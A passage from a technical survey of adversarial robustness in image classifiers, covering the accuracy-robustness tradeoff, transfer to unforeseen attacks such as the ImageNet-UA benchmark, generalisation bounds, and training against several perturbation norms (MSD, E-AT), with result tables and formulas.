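The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. The usual radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on ImageNet are also below these limits.

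Yang and colleagues proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly, both unmodified and after an attacker moves it by at most r. This classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A moved image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so its label stays correct.

Building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and no training set contains them all. The measured distances are probably also too large, since people misclassify some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255.

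*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can easily learn a perfectly accurate one. The paper argues that this doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can learn a robust classifier from the available data.

### Too little data

Yang and colleagues' own training runs suggest that generalisation is the main difficulty. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network nearly matched an ordinary network on unmodified training images (99.8% correct against 100%) but fell well behind on unmodified test images (83.5% against 93.8%). Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised one TRADES network's accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% on unmodified images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under a ten-step attack.

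*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse when data are scarce. In its simplest case, a linear model has three weights, and training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. If the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), the model learns (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight.

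When the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct output, 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second has become wrong. If the second coordinate has a variance of 10 in ordinary data and the first has a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough further examples would determine all three weights and remove the error.

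Adversarial training adds perturbed examples in a similar way, so this account predicts a smaller loss of accuracy on unmodified inputs as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues observed this decrease on CIFAR-10. They also tested the self-training method of Carmon and colleagues, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra images. All robust accuracies in the table are against a twenty-step attack at 8/255.

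| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra images, PGD training achieved higher clean and robust accuracy. Compared fairly, against an ordinary network that also had the extra images, the loss in clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

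Tsipras and colleagues had found almost the opposite. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as the dataset grew. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues that allows for both results. Against a weak attacker, the drop in clean accuracy first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. If the attacker is strong enough to change the true label, some drop remains even with unlimited data.

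The RobustBench results fit the finite-data account better than a fixed tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of new CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group rose from 84.6% in 2020 to 93.2% in 2023, and the robustness record rose too. The ten most robust models average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the whole group. Larger networks and more training images probably account for much of this. But these ten still trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points, and no one has yet shown experimentally that the loss of accuracy disappears at 8/255.

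The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation set. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under such rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

Some methods try to reduce the loss of accuracy by separating the tasks of classifying unmodified and attacked images. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on unmodified images and another on attacked ones. It keeps a running average of the two copies' weights and from time to time restarts both from that average. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, is 4.3 points below the best ordinary model, the smallest gap in Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 group.

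### Changes in gradients and in individual classes

Adversarial training also changes what a network responds to. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots look like noise for ordinary networks but follow edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones.

Tsipras and colleagues then let PGD change CIFAR-10 images by about 32/255, eight times the training radius. Attacks on robust networks often produced images that resembled another class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original. They attribute this to adversarial training making the network ignore small pixel changes, as people do. This evidence is visual, and they call the gradient experiments exploratory.

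RobustBench lists transfer learning among the uses of robust networks' features. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite several studies in which images optimised to change a robust network's output also changed what people saw.

The loss of accuracy is larger for some classes than for others. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, cites studies in which the accuracy and robustness of adversarially trained models differed markedly between classes. One of these studies found that adjusting the weight of each class in the loss function lowered overall performance. An average can hide such differences. With ten equally common classes, an average loss of 7.6 points could come from losses of 3 points in nine classes and 49 in the tenth. Anyone comparing a robust model with an ordinary one should therefore compare them class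 by class.

### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks divide images into classes much as people do, as the networks' meaningful-looking gradients might suggest. They used four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained at 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures to which the two confidently assigned different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures using eight classes. Sixty participants each saw 168 pictures and chose between the two classes for each, so ten people judged every picture.

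On pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each network agreed with the participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. A participant's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The average is about 50% by design, because each answer matches one of the two classifiers and contradicts the other. The informative result is that none of the four differed much from that average. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that shared people's category preferences would have reached 85.5% to 87.9%.

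Testing networks that were not used to create the pictures gives a fairer estimate of typical agreement. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench, which agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. Among these models, neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under PGD correlated significantly with agreement with participants.

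The study included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings models closer to human judgement. Earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, cited by Reznik and colleagues, suggests that it does. When a robust and an ordinary network disagreed about a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one. The remaining mismatch between robust networks and people is understandable, because adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only within small balls around training images, and the generated pictures did not have to lie inside any of them.

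## Testing against attacks outside the training set

Training against one perturbation set gives some protection against others, partly because the sets overlap. The two usual sets for CIFAR-10 are the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, and neither contains the other. A change from the ℓ2 ball also falls inside the ℓ∞ ball if the attacker spreads it widely enough over the image's 3,072 values.

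| Values sharing an ℓ2 change of 0.5 equally | Change to each, in levels out of 255 | Inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127.5 | No |
| 100 | 12.8 | No |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | Yes |
| All 3,072 | 2.3 | Yes |

The crossover comes at about 254 values, or 8% of the image, so ℓ∞ training covers ℓ2 attacks that spread their change widely but not concentrated ones. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) uses this relation between the norms to explain why the networks of Mądry and colleagues did well against ℓ2 attacks they had not been trained on.

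ℓ1 attacks on ordinary networks often succeed without concentrating their changes in a few values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the total ℓ1 budget fixed and limited how far any one value could move. On an ordinary wide CIFAR-10 network, one ℓ1 attack succeeded on 96.9% of the correctly classified images without the limit and on 93.0% with a limit of 8/255, which keeps every perturbation inside the standard ℓ∞ ball. Results on adversarially trained networks varied more, so an evaluator can't assume that spread-out attacks are enough to test them.

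### The MNIST network under other norms

The MNIST network that Madry et al. trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just past that radius, but it seemed robust to ℓ2 perturbations. Under ℓ2 PGD, it stayed quite accurate even at a radius of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse people.

An ℓ2 change of 4.5 spread evenly over all 784 pixels moves each pixel by only 0.16, which is within the training radius of 0.3. A change of the same ℓ2 size can also turn 20 pixels from black to white, and later attacks exploited such large changes. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, removed the 0.3 limit and used an attack that favours a small ℓ1 norm. It changed some pixels by much more than 0.3 but caused little visible distortion.

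Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, added attacks that use only the network's final answer. Their Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks to an image until the network misclassifies it. It then restores the changed pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration if the network is still wrong, until it can restore no more. Using all their attacks, they found that the smallest changes that fooled the adversarially trained network were no larger than those that fooled undefended networks, whether measured by the ℓ2 norm or by the number of changed pixels.

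PGD had overestimated the network's ℓ2 robustness because of gradient masking. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows that MNIST networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks learn features that mask the gradients useful to attacks in other norms. For example, if one of the thresholding filters described earlier computes ReLU(x − 0.4), a black pixel gives an output and a gradient of zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow, even though setting the pixel to white would raise the output to 0.6. The zero gradient is accurate within the training radius, where no permitted change to that pixel affects the filter, but it misleads attacks that can make larger changes.

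*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also found that, on MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained model was the only standard model that resisted gradient attacks but did poorly against attacks that use only the model's answer. The number of thresholding filters did not reliably predict robustness, though. A test outside the training set therefore needs to include attacks that don't use gradients, even if gradient attacks worked well inside it.

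### Other radii, norms and spatial changes on CIFAR-10

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) measured the loss of robustness on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack for the norm-bounded changes. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack changes the image's colours. In each column after the third, the attacker may use either the training set or the additional set.

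| ResNet-18 trained on | Clean | Training set only | Plus ℓ∞, 12/255 | Plus ℓ2, 1 | Plus spatial | Plus recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 47.5% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 66.5% |

Adding the recolouring attack made almost no difference, while adding the spatial attack removed nearly all robustness. The ℓ∞-trained network lost 19 points when the ℓ∞ radius increased by half.

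Transfer also depends on the dataset. On ImageNette, which has ten ImageNet classes, an ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy stayed at 49.6% when the attacker could also make ℓ2 changes of up to 1, but fell to 34.3% with the spatial attack. An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a much smaller relative change to a large photograph than to a CIFAR-10 image.

### When one kind of robustness excludes another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one perturbation set can be incompatible with robustness to another, using the task of Tsipras and colleagues. The task has one reliable feature, which equalled the label 95% of the time in the earlier example, and 10,000 weak features that each average 0.03 in the label's direction. One attacker may move every feature by 0.06, and the other has an ℓ1 budget of 2, which it can use entirely on one feature.

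| Classifier uses | Error under the ℓ∞ attacker | Error under the ℓ1 attacker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reliable feature | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| The sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

The ℓ1 attacker can reverse the reliable feature from +1 to −1, but can move the weak features' sum, which averages 300, by only 2. The ℓ∞ attacker cannot reverse the reliable feature but can move the sum by 600. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% in this setting, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

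Rotations and shifts create a similar conflict. In this version, the features form a grid, the reliable feature has a little added noise, and the attacker can move that feature to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. A classifier can ignore these positions and rely on the remaining weak features, but an ℓ∞ attacker can then reverse its answer. The average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

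Real images are far more complicated than such distributions, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that these distributions do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. But they cite earlier experiments in which training against ℓ∞ attacks sometimes reduced robustness to rotations and shifts.

### The first ImageNet-UA benchmark

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) systematically tested whether robustness to one kind of attack transfers to others. They trained 48 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, using eight kinds of attack at various strengths. They also ran a smaller version on CIFAR-10, with calibrated strengths for five of the attacks.

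Three of the eight attacks were the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The other five were:

- Elastic, which warps the image smoothly.
- JPEG, which changes the frequency values that the JPEG format stores and converts them back to pixels.
- Fog, which adds patches of simulated fog.
- Snow, which adds simulated snowflakes.
- Gabor, which covers the image with striped noise.

Each attack optimises its parameters against the model. Optimised fog and snow affected classifiers much more than random fog and snow did, even though the optimised snowflakes were fainter.

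Attacks differ in strength, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with models trained on the attack in question. For attack A at size ε, let ATA(A, ε) be the best accuracy that adversarial training against A achieved. For a model M with accuracy Acc, the score for Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR) is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

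For the ℓ∞ attack, the six reference accuracies add up to 362.8. A model with accuracies of 80, 70, 50, 20, 5 and 0% at the six sizes would score 100 × 225/362.8, or 62. A score of 100 means the model does as well as models trained on that attack, but those models can also do badly. For example, the reference accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 32 is only 12.9%.

The six sizes cover a wide range because results from a narrow range can mislead. One ℓ2-trained model seemed to resist small Elastic changes well but failed against large ones. Under attack at the smallest size, an adversarially trained model is about as accurate as an ordinary model is on unmodified images. At the largest size, its accuracy falls below 25% or the modified images confuse people.

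The unforeseen-attack score, mUAR, is the average UAR across the ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor attacks. The table gives results for models trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, with radii measured on a 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unforeseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
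| ℓ∞, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, radius 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Some robustness clearly transfers to attacks outside the training set. Training with an ℓ∞ radius of only 1 more than doubled the unforeseen-attack score and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. But raising the radius from 4 to 32 increased the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 while reducing the unforeseen-attack score from 42.3 to 31.8. Testing only ℓ∞ attacks would have made the radius-32 model look much more robust.

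Kang and colleagues conclude that the model fits ℓ∞ changes too closely at large radii. Lower clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the decline, since the ℓ2 model with radius 4,800 has even lower clean accuracy but an unforeseen-attack score of 50.5. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), gives the example of ℓ1 attacks, under which accuracy first rose and then fell as the ℓ∞ training radius increased.

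ℓ2 training transferred best, but the gap to training on the right attack remained large. For each attack, the best model in the study scored above 80, and often above 90. Methods without adversarial examples also helped a little. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, raised an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 with no adversarial training.

### The revised benchmark

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the paper in 2023 under the same title and expanded the collection to 19 attacks outside the norm balls, 18 of them new. Each attack is a function A that turns an image x and some adjustable parameters δ into a new image, with the perturbation set

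$$S_x^{A,\varepsilon}=\{A(x,\delta):\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

PGD searches over δ instead of over the pixels. In the Wood attack, for example, δ controls rings like those in wood grain, which the attack lays over the image. Defenders are not allowed to train on the test attacks.

The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight core attacks at a medium strength, which Kaufmann and colleagues checked with a human study. They don't divide it by a reference accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the 2019 score. The table gives UA2 and three of its eight components. Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over the image, so it is the closest of the eight to a sticker or patch.

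| ImageNet network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% |
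| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but in this table the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50's whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, it averages 10.2%, compared with 10.4% for the ℓ∞-trained network.

Adversarial training gave the ResNet-50 almost no protection against Kaleidoscope. DINOv2, a large network pre-trained on images without labels, did far better on that attack and had the highest UA2 overall. A network therefore does not need to be robust in a norm ball to have a good UA2, though the two are correlated across models. None of these networks is close to robust, since even DINOv2 misclassifies more than 70% of attacked images on average.

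Combining adversarial training with general image augmentation looks promising. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, the augmentation method PixMix scored 15.0% alone, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 scored 41.4%, and the two together scored 47.4%. Adding PixMix to ℓ∞ training also raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

Resistance to random corruptions is a poor predictor of these results. Kaufmann and colleagues compared their attacks with ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corruptions such as blur and snow. Accuracy on ImageNet-C correlated with accuracy under the attacks before optimisation. After optimisation, the pattern across models was more similar to the one for norm-bounded attacks.

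### Pre-trained networks and common corruptions

Many practitioners now adapt a pre-trained network instead of training one from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies how this choice affects transfer. It combines 40 pre-trained networks, two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES), three ways of adapting the network and six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. Each was trained on ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and tested on unmodified images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and 11 corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression.

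The best configuration was a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-base, pre-trained with labels on a large version of ImageNet and adapted with TRADES. It averaged 66% accuracy over all datasets and tests. On two of the six datasets, the best configurations exceeded 80% accuracy on every type of test.

Networks that were adversarially trained during pre-training did best when adaptation was short or changed only the last layer. But with 50 epochs of full adaptation, the best of them ranked ninth out of 80. Larger networks did better overall, and small networks did best when they combined convolution with attention.

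A configuration that did well on one type of test usually did well on the others. The average absolute rank correlation was 0.80 overall, 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. The ℓ∞ result is therefore a reasonable way to rank large networks on these tests, but a high correlation doesn't mean accuracy stays the same from one test to another. A better pre-trained network can improve all the scores at once. The tests leave out patches, rotations and optimised weather effects, on which earlier models did much worse.

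Some recent work still defines unseen attacks narrowly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, uses ℓ∞ changes to tune defences that clean the image before classification, then treats ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks as unseen. Success on that test gives little information about how the defences perform against spatial attacks or overlays.

### When one set bounds the error on another

Dai and colleagues analyse when low loss on the perturbations used in training implies low loss on a different set used in testing. The source set S contains the versions of an image allowed during training, and the target set T contains those allowed in testing. If S contains T, low loss on S implies low loss on T, because the worst loss over T can't exceed the worst loss over S. They call an attack unforeseen if T contains all of S and other versions of the image as well.

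Split the model into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g. The variation of h over a set N is the average, over images, of the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,N(x)}\ \lVert h(a)-h(b)\rVert_2\Big].$$

Suppose g enlarges distances by at most a factor σ, and the loss changes by at most ρ times any change in the output of g. Writing L_S and L_T for the average worst-case losses, Dai and colleagues prove that

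$$L_T-L_S\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

An image's worst version in S and its worst version in T both belong to T, so the distance between their features is at most the maximum in the definition. Multiplying that maximum by σ gives a bound on the change in the output, and multiplying the result by ρ gives a bound on the change in the loss.

The trainer doesn't know T and can only measure V(h, S). The bound becomes useful if there is an expansion function s, which must approach zero as its input does, such that

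$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor the model could learn. Reducing variation on the source set then also limits it on the target. For linear features, doubling the radius of a ball exactly doubles the variation. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function also exists between different norms, provided that the features do not respond vastly more to some directions than to others.

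Ordinary training has no such guarantee. Its source set contains only the original image, so the variation is always zero, whatever the features do elsewhere. Training in a ball can have the same problem if the network is flexible enough. Two ReLUs can compute

$$r(x)=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.7)}{0.4},$$

which is 0 for every x up to 0.3 and 1 for every x from 0.7. On black and white pixels, this feature has no variation within the MNIST training radius of 0.3. An attacker who can change one pixel completely still moves it from 0 to 1, so no expansion function covers that attack.

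Even when the bound applies, it can be too loose to be useful. With cross-entropy applied directly to the class scores, ρ is at most √2. If the scores can move by a distance of 3 within T, the bound limits the increase in loss only to about 4.2, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a total loss of about 2.3.

The theory also suggests a training method. Variation regularisation adds the source variation, multiplied by a weight λ, to the adversarial loss:

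$$\max_{a\,\in\,S(x)}L(f(a),y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,S(x)}\ \lVert h(a)-h(b)\rVert_2.$$

For the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.5 raised accuracy from 4.4% to 18.6% with the spatial attack added, and from 28.1% to 33.7% with the larger ℓ∞ radius. Accuracy with ℓ2 changes added fell slightly, from 24.9% to 24.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. For the ℓ2-trained network, a weight of 1 raised accuracy with the spatial attack added from 0.8% to 34.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 3.3 points.

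To test whether an expansion function might exist for real networks, Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each source norm. In all four comparisons between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sets, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation. This result supports the method for networks trained in this way, but they do not prove that such a function exists for neural networks in general.

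## Training against several sets or a broader one

A trainer who expects more than one kind of attack can train against several perturbation sets at once, train against one broader set, or plan to update the model when new attacks appear.

### Two objectives for several sets

Suppose the attacker may use any of the sets S₁ to Sₙ, for example an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 ball. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training objectives for this case. The maximum objective trains on the most damaging perturbation from any of the sets:

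$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\ \max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The average objective trains on the worst perturbation from each set:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

If the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss on an image to 2.0 and the ℓ1 attack raises it to 0.5, the maximum objective uses only the ℓ∞ version, while the average objective gives both versions equal weight. Either way, the trainer runs a separate attack for each set, so three sets take about three times the attack computation of one.

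The corresponding test for a model trained against several perturbation sets is union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how often they succeed on the same images.

PGD needs a different step for the ℓ1 norm. The steepest ℓ1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient, which makes the search very slow. Tramèr and Boneh instead change every value whose gradient exceeds a chosen percentile. If the perturbation set also limits how far each value may move, the attack should respect both that limit and the ℓ1 limit at every step. Shirian and colleagues found that doing so preserved up to 88 percentage points more of an ℓ1 attack's success than clipping the perturbation only at the end.

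### Why two sets can conflict

In the earlier example of incompatible sets, no classifier has an average error below 50%. The ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features and the ℓ1 attacker reverses the reliable one, so an input from one class under the first attack can look identical to an input from the opposite class under the second.

| Input | Reliable feature | Average of each weak feature |
|---|---|---|
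| Positive, after the ℓ∞ attack | +1 in 95% of cases | −0.03 |
| Negative, after the ℓ1 attack | +1 in 95% of cases | −0.03 |

Any answer that is right for one row is wrong for the other, so the two error rates add up to at least 100%. The same holds for negative inputs after the ℓ∞ attack and positive inputs after the ℓ1 attack. The error averaged over both classes and both attacks is therefore at least 50%.

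### The measured losses

Real images may not have this structure, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on pairs of attacks. The ℓ∞ radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 radius was about 7.8, and the spatial attack rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. The table gives union accuracy. The ceiling is the lower of the accuracies of two specialised networks, each tested only on the attack it was trained against.

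| Attacks | Trained on ℓ∞ only | Trained on the other only | Average objective | Maximum objective | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and spatial | 0.2% | 0.0% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 16.4% | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and spatial | 8.7% | 0.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

Joint training is far better than training on the wrong attack but falls five to eight points short of the ceiling. With 1,000 test images, the differences between the two objectives are too small to favour either.

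Some of the shortfall probably comes from training rather than from an unavoidable conflict. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black borders, so a classifier could recognise them and use a model trained on rotations only for those images. That would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, about 77%, but training on the average objective reached only 73.0%. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks also reached 100% accuracy on the training set, a sign that they had memorised images.

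Training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together worked less well on MNIST, where union accuracy was about 50%. The networks learned the same gradient-masking filters as the ℓ∞-trained network described earlier. Networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks alone seemed genuinely robust to those attacks, yet the ℓ∞-trained network had a lower loss on the gradient-based versions of them. A network can therefore do well on the joint training objective by masking its gradients, even when the training attack takes many steps.

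An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, using part of the budget for each. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier. With the earlier weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a radius of 0.3, the ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by 1.05 and the ℓ1 attack by 0.6, so half of each lowers it by only 0.825. This mix also had little effect on the CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts did much more damage, lowering accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, so robustness to each attack separately does not guarantee robustness to their combination.

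### Multi steepest descent

The maximum objective runs each attack to the end before comparing them. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter compare the norms at every step instead. Their attack, multi steepest descent (MSD), works as follows:

1. Start from the original image and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Make one candidate step for each norm: a sign step for ℓ∞, a step along the gradient for ℓ2, and a step on the values with the largest gradients for ℓ1.
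3. Project each candidate to the ball for its own norm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

The search can switch norms as it runs, but it always ends inside one of the balls. Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
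| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Average objective | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Maximum objective | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy, compared with 42.1% for the maximum objective. It was also easier to tune. About 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the maximum-objective runs exceeded even 40%.

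MSD's advantage on CIFAR-10 did not appear in a later comparison. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same type of network with nearly the same radii and measured 43.9% for MSD and 44.0% for the maximum objective. The 12-point gap in the original study probably came from differences in how well each method was tuned. MSD is still faster, since it needs only one gradient per step for all three norms.

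### Fine-tuning with two norms

Croce and Hein reduced the computation further by training only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. They argued from the linear case, where a mixture of two perturbations never does more damage than the worse of the two, so a classifier that resists both balls also resists every mixture of points from them. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ1 radius of 12 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the union of the two balls has a radius of 0.22, while the largest that fits inside the set of all mixtures has a radius of about 0.6, which covers the usual 0.5. Deep networks are not linear, but those trained this way did resist ℓ2 attacks.

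The method, E-AT, uses one attack per batch and more often chooses the norm on which the model currently does worse. If the recent error is 80% under ℓ1 attacks and 40% under ℓ∞ attacks, it picks ℓ1 for two thirds of the batches. The table shows the effect of fine-tuning a ResNet-18, already trained against ℓ∞ attacks, for three epochs.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
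|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| Random choice of norm | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| Average objective | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| Maximum objective | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

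Eight minutes of E-AT raised union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by about four percentage points. The drop was larger for one of the strongest networks of the time, whose ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3% while its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised a small vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%.

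### When joint training does not help

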